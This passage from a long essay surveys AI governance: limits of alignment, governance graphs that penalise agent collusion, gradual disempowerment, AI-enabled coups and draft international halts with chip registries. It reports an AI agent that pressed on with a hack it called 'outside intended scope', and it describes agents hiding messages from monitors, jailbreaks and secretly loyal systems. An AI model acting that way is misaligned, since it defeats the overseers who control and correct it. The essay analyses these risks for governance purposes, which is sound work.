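Another commenter objected to the word "neverending". He argued that the problems of building institutions and coordinating countries will change completely if people manage to control or align powerful AI, and that humanity will be extinct if they fail. He expected humanity to hand over control to some kind of successor, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence, during a crucial period of "at most a few decades". He thought most of today's institutional problems would then become obsolete, because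 smarter, more competent minds could overcome them.

Casper thought this depended on the idea that ordinary human institutions would inevitably lose control to a small regime, or that they should. He considered that unlikely for the reasons in his essay, and warned that people can easily use such a view to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that he had no small regime in mind. He meant that being smarter solves most coordination problems, and could do so more honourably than past methods did. Casper apologised for seeming to suggest that the commenter wanted humanity to lose control, but didn't answer the point about intelligence.

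More intelligent negotiators and inspectors would help where coordination fails because monitoring is expensive or nobody can find terms that suit everyone. But some coordination fails because each party gains by cheating. Greater intelligence doesn't remove that incentive, and it may make the parties better at hiding what they do. So it might make some of today's institutions obsolete without ending the need for institutions. Even on the commenter's timetable, the work would last longer than the ten years of Greenblatt's most ambitious plan, so whether the task is permanent matters less for what governments should build now than for whether they should ever plan to dismantle it.

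### Großmann's three claims

Casper thinks alignment is probably good enough already. Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, starts from nearly the opposite premise and reaches a similar conclusion about institutions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), he argues that alignment isn't well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general where it is defined, and that even guaranteed alignment wouldn't prevent the harm from AI. He uses the word broadly, to include acting in accordance with human values as well as doing what developers or users intend.

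Großmann argues that alignment is poorly defined, starting with the problem of hindsight. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, its action would have seemed aligned. If transformers later did severe harm to society, anyone judging by results would have to call the same action misaligned. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. But then they must agree on a target, and human values differ between people, conflict with each other and change. AI may itself change them, for instance if constant contact with AI systems makes people more willing to let those systems act on their own.

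Großmann considers the reply that AI could follow principles chosen by a fair process, with no need to find the one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible, but says it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats that difficulty as normal. He borrows the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party delegates a task to another that may have different aims or know things the first doesn't. An AI system could pursue its objective perfectly and openly and still serve its owners at the expense of the people it affects. LaCroix would ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and he thinks institutions have to keep answering that question, with ways for affected communities to contest the answers.

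These are good reasons not to leave the choice of values to engineers. They are weaker objections to alignment in the narrower sense, because some failures are obvious under any reasonable target. Großmann's introduction describes one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the Hugging Face hack a misalignment incident. One of the agents wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue, since the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. It is clear without a theory of human values that OpenAI didn't intend this. The incident also counts against Casper's estimate that alignment is already good enough, although the agent's remark about its peers gives some support to Casper's and Großmann's concern about interactions between AI systems.

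Großmann's second claim is that no general method can guarantee an AI system is aligned. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method that handles all cases can take explosively longer as networks get larger. For systems that can run any program, whether they satisfy an alignment property is undecidable in general, which means no procedure can always give an answer. Testing can't provide a guarantee either, because a finite number of tests can't certify behaviour over an unlimited range of situations.

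His most concrete example involves useful knowledge that can't be separated from harmful knowledge. A user asks a model to build a secure chat application, and the model's rules forbid it to attack software. The model finds a previously unknown weakness in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids it with an unusual workaround. The model hasn't attacked any software, but anyone who studies the workaround may learn where the weakness is. Preventing the leak would mean limiting the model's ability to write secure software.

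The mathematical results are about the worst case, and Großmann says they don't show that every restricted system is hard to check. Whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop is also undecidable, yet programmers routinely write programs they can prove will stop, because they choose which programs to write. Developers could similarly choose designs that are easier to check, or regulators could accept strong evidence in place of proof, as they would with Carlsmith's safety cases.

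Großmann replies that general guarantees must cover rare cases, and that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a hundred times a day. Society can live with a hundred bad emails a day, but not with a single successful takeover. The arithmetic therefore supports caution most strongly for systems that could do irreversible harm, which are the systems for which Carlsmith wants restraint.

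The hardness results apply to government inspectors as well as company engineers. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no monitor can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Institutions can still limit the damage, assign responsibility and respond quickly, none of which requires a perfect verdict in advance.

Großmann's third claim is that alignment wouldn't be sufficient even if the first two problems went away. For example, police forces can use software that predicts where crime will happen. If it sends more officers to one area, they observe more crime there, which leads the software to send still more. A study he cites found that this feedback loop can run out of control even when officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Each recommendation might look acceptable on its own, but the loop causes harm.

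He also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic sets for its model Claude, and found that groups achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on the ethical principles. Mason Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting ones, although agents that discussed collusion didn't always go through with it. A third study, of how opinions spread, defined an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position. It found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite position.

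As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A group might only bring out flaws that its members already had, in which case better alignment of the members would help. And an agent that drops its default opinion hasn't obviously gone against anyone's intentions. The experiments do show that safety training on single models doesn't guarantee good behaviour in groups. The stronger claim, that perfectly aligned agents can do harm together, rests on arguments like Critch's about factories and a river, which don't show how often this would happen or how bad it would be.

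Großmann calls alignment research an important form of risk control, but he rejects the view that development should stop until somebody solves alignment and can then safely resume. He thinks waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. He wants developers and public bodies to study AI's effects on society after release as well as before, and to respond together when something goes wrong, for instance when AI agents flood a public agency with applications. Whoever deploys an agent should remain identifiable and accountable for what it does.

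### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, had made a related argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, are ordinary emails. The harm is in the linked page, which isn't shown to the model, so a model could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help with disinformation, because someone could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context.

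They therefore want most defences against misuse to be where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also think outsiders with different incentives should lead the testing of models, because a company is better off not looking for some risks. If it finds that its model gives dangerous answers, it can train the model to stop. But if it finds that criminals can combine many harmless answers into an attack, it may have no fix, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a useful tool for crime.

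Casper cites the essay to support his view that alignment isn't safety, but its scope is narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and said that their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. It barely covers a system that knows the context and acts against its developer's wishes anyway, as the agent in the Hugging Face case did. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket rule. Some measures work best on the model and others on the product or the setting in which people use it, so choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

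The website takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society but isn't a separate species or a potential superintelligence. The essay presents this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and recommend a policy of resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

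Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the warning in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing against a writer who thought that AI's emergent abilities justified restricting what companies may release. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, quotes their three objections to extraordinary measures: they restrict people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in the alternative to such measures.

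This puts them at odds with many others who see safety as a lasting job for institutions. They oppose extraordinary measures like the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have the power to enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. Resilience is also easier to agree on, because much of it is worth having even apart from AI risk. One reader of their 2024 essay gave the example of better ventilation in buildings, which would reduce the spread of ordinary viruses as well as engineered ones.

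Resilience depends on surviving the harm and learning from it. That works for phishing and most industrial accidents, but it can't be the whole plan for something that might kill everyone or permanently take control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such systems are unlikely in the foreseeable future, though they say this is their median prediction and they can't be certain. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, calls it "deeply wrong" to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons, since a dangerous technology makes strengthening defences more urgent.

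### Rules for groups of AI agents

If the problem lies in how AI agents interact, institutions might govern the agents directly, as well as the companies that make them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with what they call a governance graph. They doubt that training can ever ensure that capable agents keep to their developers' aims, so they want rules and penalties that work whatever the agents' aims are.

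The rules in the governance graph follow the definition used by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. A norm specifies who must do what, and when, while a rule adds a penalty for not complying. Training gives an AI agent norms, which it may override when a goal gives it enough reason to. The governance graph adds penalties for doing so.

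The system has a public list of rules (which Pierucci and colleagues call the manifest), a monitor that checks the agents' actions and messages against it, and a controller that imposes penalties. In one version, an agent that keeps breaking rules moves from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, losing abilities or income on the way. It can work its way back through good behaviour. Nobody has to look inside the agent, so the same rules can apply to agents from different companies, and a regulator can inspect the rules without seeing any company's secrets.

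An agent is worse off breaking a rule if the penalty S is larger than the gain G. Pierucci and colleagues set S above the largest gain that any agent could get by breaking the rules alone, so obeying is each agent's best choice as long as the others obey.

This assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a fraction p of them, the penalty must exceed G/p. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and the penalty is 15. The agent loses 5 if it is always caught, but comes out 2.5 ahead on average if it is caught half the time, so the penalty would have to exceed 20. Collusion makes this harder. Agents that cheat together may each gain more than any could alone, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite work showing that agents can hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text.

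They also claim that a governance graph would greatly reduce the work of inspection. Without one, inspectors checking a thousand agents for trouble would also have to examine all 499,500 pairs of them. With one, they would check the rules once and then keep track of the thousand agents. But a monitor looking for collusion also has to compare what different agents are doing, so some of the work of checking pairs remains.

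Pierucci and colleagues tested governance graphs in a simulated market where agents decide how much to produce, measuring collusion and harm to consumers. Penalties suit that setting because an agent that wants to trade loses something when it is suspended. An agent that could disable the monitor, or copy itself somewhere the controller can't reach, would have much less to lose, so Byrnes's objection still applies to it. Penalties push agents that do depend on the market towards whatever the manifest prescribes, and Pierucci and colleagues leave that choice to the institution's designers.

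## Why aligned AI could still leave power in too few hands

Even if researchers solved the technical problem and every AI system reliably did what its owner intended, concentration of power would remain a danger. Casper is doubtful about a monopoly because existing power structures are hard to overthrow. But those structures are made up of people who work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and in 2025 several writers described how obedient machines could replace those people.

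### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states often give people roughly what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think these systems' need for human work may matter more. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for each other. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and run short of money or protection if they treat these people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

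If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't, and states that keep human officials and soldiers will fall behind rivals that automate. Wages will then make up a smaller share of the economy, and ordinary people will control a smaller share of spending. Workers will no longer win much by striking, while companies that own AI will have more money to lobby for rules that favour further automation. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what it is told. As with Critch's factories on a river, each owner may be making a reasonable choice.

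People could become richer while losing power. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", dividends or state payments keep people comfortable, but most economic activity serves purposes they didn't choose. In the worse outcome, "absolute disempowerment", AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

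*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a third of the useful work, they would keep a good deal of bargaining power. A limit on AI capability could therefore prevent gradual disempowerment as well as a takeover by misaligned systems, if it came early enough. But wages might not give much warning that people were losing bargaining power. In an economic model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

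In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the incentives of states and companies and compare AI with oil. Some oil-rich countries have governments that neglect their citizens, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need of productive, educated taxpayers. It can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect in many more countries.

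AI could remove a government's financial reason to educate its citizens. To use invented numbers, suppose that educating a child costs a government $150,000 and adds $600,000 to what the child will earn, of which the government collects 30% in tax. It gets back $180,000, so the schooling pays for itself. If competition from AI halves the extra earnings, the government gets back only $90,000 and loses $60,000 on each pupil. It would then have no financial reason to pay for schools, though it might still do so because voters insist or because its leaders think education is good in itself.

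Norway has a lot of oil and has remained a well-governed democracy, so the curse isn't inevitable. It had strong institutions and a broad tax base before it found the oil, which suggests that what a country builds beforehand matters a great deal. That fits one of the remedies *The Intelligence Curse* proposes, which is to democratise institutions as AI grows more powerful. Norway is less reassuring in another way, because oil money can replace taxes, but the government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, run its other industries and serve in its army, and AI could do that work too.

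How quickly AI could do that work is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), an interview, covers obstacles to automation such as tacit knowledge, workers' unwritten know-how. Tacit knowledge gives experienced workers some protection, but they may lose that protection if their employers record how they work and train AI on the records.

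### Coups without accomplices

Power could also change hands much faster. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state. Plotters have always needed many other people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to run the government afterwards, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody.

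Suppose a coup plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The plot would stay secret less than once in 20,000 attempts. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people had to know, it would stay secret about 82% of the time. Real conspirators do better than the first figure suggests, because soldiers tend to watch each other and go along with whichever side seems to be winning. Still, needing fewer people makes a coup easier, and obedient AI could reduce the number to almost none.

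Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could leave power in too few hands. A head of state or a company's chief executive might openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a secret loyalty that an army or a ministry doesn't notice when it adopts them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

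A government that replaced its police with machines to save money could unintentionally make it easier for a later leader to stay in office illegally. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human security forces limit a government because they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated forces would do neither unless somebody designed them to, and they might also predict protests and break them up before they grew.

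A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the state and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. This risk arises only if alignment isn't solved, but it gives people who worry mainly about misalignment a reason to worry about coups too.

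### Courts, voters and AI advisers

If AI does what its owners want, ordinary people could have aligned AI too. An honest AI adviser could explain to a voter what a thousand-page bill would do, or prepare a lawsuit for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Courts could strike down abuses, and voters could remove the people responsible. This is a serious reply, especially to gradual disempowerment, because nobody plans it and most people would presumably want to stop it if they understood it.

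Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check, arguing that influence between these systems can harm people as easily as protect them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. They also warn that protecting people in one area can leave them exposed in another. If the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people don't go hungry, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects them from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they read and hear.

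These examples show that checks can fail or backfire, but not that they usually will. Tobacco companies eventually lost many of their fights over advertising and smoking in public places, but this took decades, and the public kept its votes and economic influence throughout. Kulveit and colleagues think people may be losing both kinds of influence while they try to use them.

Even if an AI adviser tells a citizen that an order is illegal and a judge agrees, somebody still has to act on the ruling. Today officials, police and soldiers do that, and they may side with the court against the president. If machines do these jobs, the outcome depends on whether their designers made them follow the law or the person giving the orders. A military AI that refused an unlawful command would be less aligned with its commander, but it would make everyone else safer. Solving alignment would let designers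 build either kind, but it wouldn't settle which they should build or give the public a way to check which they had built.

### Why better alignment can help the wrong people

Whoever can retrain an AI system can change whom it serves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this creates a trade-off for AGI that is much better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned system may take over, while people may use an aligned one to do terrible things, including subjugating everyone else. Complicated plans for misuse would be very hard to carry out with a system that didn't reliably follow instructions, so alignment research removes an obstacle to them.

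Another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had argued that this follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. Developers could in principle align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally, rather than only its operators. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to take over but not well enough to help with a long criminal plan, though the opposite is also possible. So they test whether the trade-off holds for the methods that developers actually use.

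Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Training for harmlessness is supposed to prevent that, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around it, and a developer can cheaply overwrite it with a tiny amount of further training. Anthropic's researchers developed constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback by following written principles, and acknowledged that the method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Developers can also use representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make a model either more or less honest.

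Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the danger depends on access. Anyone who can send a model text can attempt a jailbreak, but retraining it requires deeper access, and normally only its developer can alter its internal activity. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the skill and hardware can do all three, as can a thief who steals the weights. The developers are the most obvious risk, since they can retrain a safe system to serve their own ends, or a government can force them to retrain it.

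All this evidence comes from language models much weaker than the AGI in the argument, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They don't measure how much any method raises the risk, and they don't think the trade-off is reason enough to give up on alignment. If, to use invented figures, alignment work cut the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 5% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 15%, the total risk would fall from 35% to 20%, and the work would be well worth doing.

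They suggest research that might avoid the trade-off, such as work on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions and doesn't make it easier to redirect. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might also be very good at resisting it. But customers may not want an assistant that refuses them. Some safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it after building it, but that would also help anyone who got hold of it and wanted to change its goals.

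Most governance measures look better by this standard. External risk assessments, liability for harm and anything that makes companies race less should reduce misalignment, misuse or both, without increasing either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that institutions have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because no social arrangement can restrain a hostile system once it is powerful enough. If they are right, alignment research matters most for preventing a sudden takeover, and institutions matter most for limiting misuse, which better alignment might make worse.

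### Checks, wide access and defence

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose checks inside the organisations that build and use powerful AI. Companies and governments would set rules for what the systems may do and train them to refuse to help with a coup. Outside auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. No small group would have sole access to the most capable systems, and strong AI would go to other branches of government as well as the executive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to consider misuse by developers as well as customers, and want companies to publish enough about their training to show whose interests they put first.

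These checks are meant to constrain the people best placed to evade them. A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal AI can also influence which auditors the company hires. Detecting a hidden loyalty is also a hard technical problem, closely related to detecting goals that nobody intended an AI to have. So this kind of governance relies on some of the research that supporters of buying time want to protect.

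Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the slower process. They suggest tracking how much of GDP goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. The usual statistics might not reveal the problem, because economic growth could look excellent throughout.

Another remedy is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI, so that no single group has a decisive advantage and people stay useful to the economy. Publishing model weights is the most thorough way to do this, and it also helps independent safety researchers who can't afford to train large models.

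But wide access also gives careless and malicious users dangerous capabilities. If ten million people have a system that could help them start an epidemic, and one in a million would try, there would be ten attempts. Nobody can recall published weights after the first attempt. AI's usefulness for such attacks has been changing quickly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 experiments that found no significant difference between attack plans made with the internet alone and those made with a language model as well. By 2025 they could cite evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models were becoming useful for this kind of work. They think that in some realistic situations, publishing weights probably reduces the risk of concentrated power while increasing the risk of misuse.

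Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes reducing that conflict through "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though he also uses the "d" for "decentralised" and "democratic". People would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. If defence stays ahead, a society can let many people have powerful tools without needing a powerful authority to watch them all.

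Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much of this as resilience. But d/acc fully answers the risks of wide access only if a defence exists for each dangerous ability and people can deploy it in time. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, but refitting a country's buildings with air filters would take years, and an engineered virus could spread in weeks. For threats like that, even a supporter of d/acc might want to delay the dangerous ability until the defence is ready.

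### Whether restraint itself concentrates power

Delaying AI development might also concentrate power, which Carlsmith says is his most prominent worry about capability restraint doing harm. He doesn't think every kind of restraint carries this risk. A company that drops out of the race gains no control over anybody. A national regulator can tell companies whether they may proceed without building AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. That gives the regulator power over companies, but governments already routinely regulate new technologies.

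The regulator's role is much harder to separate from the builder's when rival countries are involved. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither may build a more powerful system until an international body approves its safety case. To judge the American case, the body's staff may need to see the American project's most valuable secrets. If some of the staff are Chinese, or might be working for China, the American government will assume that the secrets will leak, perhaps straight to a hidden Chinese project. China would have the same fear about American staff.

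The countries could share all their methods, or merge their work into one international project. Alternatively, one country or coalition could become strong enough to decide for everyone, perhaps by using AI for military dominance. In either case, the same people would both build the most powerful AI and decide who else may build it. Carlsmith finds the military version especially worrying, even when the dominant coalition is democratic. He also worries about enforcement, because governments can look for large data centres, but stopping people from secretly improving algorithms would take a surveillance system that he calls "extremely scary in itself".

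A complete halt avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to review anyone's secrets if no new system will be approved. So the staged restraint that Carlsmith prefers is more likely than a blanket ban to centralise AI development. The problem is therefore worse for people who want to buy time for alignment than for people who want to prohibit superintelligence, though a long ban would still need strong enforcement.

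But a race without restraint could also end in a monopoly. A leading company or country could use its AI to speed up its own research, widen its lead, and eventually turn that lead into economic or military dominance, with no treaty or inspectors to hold it back. Carlsmith accepts that the default path has this danger. He adds that even governments that don't believe in misalignment might join a slowdown to stop a rival from seeking supremacy, and that more time would let countries fit AI into their systems of checks and balances.

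The strength of the rejoinder depends on whether a lead in AI becomes decisive. Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies suggests that leads are still short. They could lengthen if AI begins to do most AI research, since the leader would have the best researchers. But Carlsmith notes that people who discuss alignment often take a decisive advantage for granted, and he thinks this assumption could be quite harmful if wrong. A government that believes the winner takes everything has more reason to race, and its rivals have more reason to attack it before it wins.

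Extra time may also help less with the distribution of power than with alignment. Technical knowledge mostly accumulates during a pause, but power can become more concentrated, for instance if governments and their armed forces take over decisions that companies used to make. Carlsmith adds that it is harder to say when a society is "ready" than when a technical problem has been solved.

He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving their powers expiry dates and requiring them to be open about how they use those powers. Expiry dates limit how long anyone can abuse the powers, but they also mean a country that wants to cheat knows how long it has to wait.

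In a January 2025 essay, Buterin suggested a more mechanical safeguard, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. Each signature would work for every chip, so nobody could keep their own machines running while switching off a rival's. This would remove one danger of putting a single powerful state in charge, which is that it could exempt itself. Alignment research would not be exempt either, and would have to share the remaining 1 to 10% of computing power with every other large user of AI chips.

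## How an international slowdown would be agreed and checked

Buterin's soft pause relies on chips that stop working without a signature, a feature that AI chips already in use lack. Governments that wanted to slow AI development in the next few years would have to find those chips, let rivals inspect them, and agree on who decides what people may run on them. Two proposals address these problems in the most detail, and both begin with the United States and China, which lead frontier AI development. One would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue. The other would let AI systems improve under a limit that the two countries raise together.

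### A halt with no fixed end

The proposal for a halt comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty and comment on its articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is too high to accept. By their estimate, the United States could stop alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. So they want a worldwide halt.

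The draft sets its limits by the compute that goes into training.

| Training compute, in arithmetic operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³, as further training of an AI system older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill, and several models from 2025 already exceeded it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much compute makes a system dangerous, and better training methods will get more capability out of the same compute. They included the rule about older systems because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025 and had published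 the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those weights, but they can try to stop people from improving the models much.

To enforce the limits, governments would register the chips. Any group of linked chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the coalition's technical body. The draft measures capacity in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of every chip's location and type, with serial numbers where it had them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large private data centres could stay where they are, with the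 same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a cluster that size would take a long time to break the rules. They calculate that it would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a prohibited model on an unregistered cluster would be slow. But the same cluster would pass the 10²³ limit on improving older models in only about ten weeks.

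Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to spot from its size and electricity use, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They aren't sure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. To find the smaller ones, governments would have to use sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy the chips, which would give them a reason to join.

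### Why the draft restricts research

Chip limits alone would fail if researchers kept improving training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, so a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. Their draft agreement therefore prohibits research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, and restricts larger approved training runs to methods on an official list. It would still allow specialised work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

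Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the rules could be narrow, and point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Governments would check on these people through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. I expect this to be the weakest part of the halt, because governments can't track ideas by electricity use or serial number, as they can chips. But the restrictions are hard to leave out, because if research continued at its usual pace, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including ordinary people's.

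The coalition would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and its members could then disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. The draft includes a process for settling disputes so that countries don't take such measures unnecessarily.

The proposed halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders lift the restrictions when alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse exist, and an internationally monitored project is ready to build the technology cautiously. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The halt could last for decades, and the United States or China could prolong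 it, since each would have a veto.

This is mostly a plan for buying time, though the inspectors, the chip register and the monitored project would still be needed after the halt. Like the open-ended halts Grace described, this one could become permanent, for instance if the conditions about power or unemployment were never clearly met.

### Ten years under a rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by following a programme called Plan A. The story is a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum post, lists six authors, including Larsen and Greenblatt. Greenblatt's own "Plan A" was a label for any future with strong international cooperation.

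Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By design, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario is therefore a way to test whether the plan would work if a competent government tried it, but it isn't evidence that any government would try it.

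In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a scenario in which a series of alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it has lost control of the race. The US proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. While they negotiate, both countries stop training new systems and use data centres only to run existing ones.

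The few companies that design and make AI chips may sell them only to licensed customers. Governments also trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. Each country moves its chips to licensed data centres, which Plan A calls "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can see what the chips are doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

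Scher and colleagues point out that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number as well as their share of the total. If the world had, for illustration, the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, which could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The two teams disagree about how dangerous a system trained at MIRI's limit would be.

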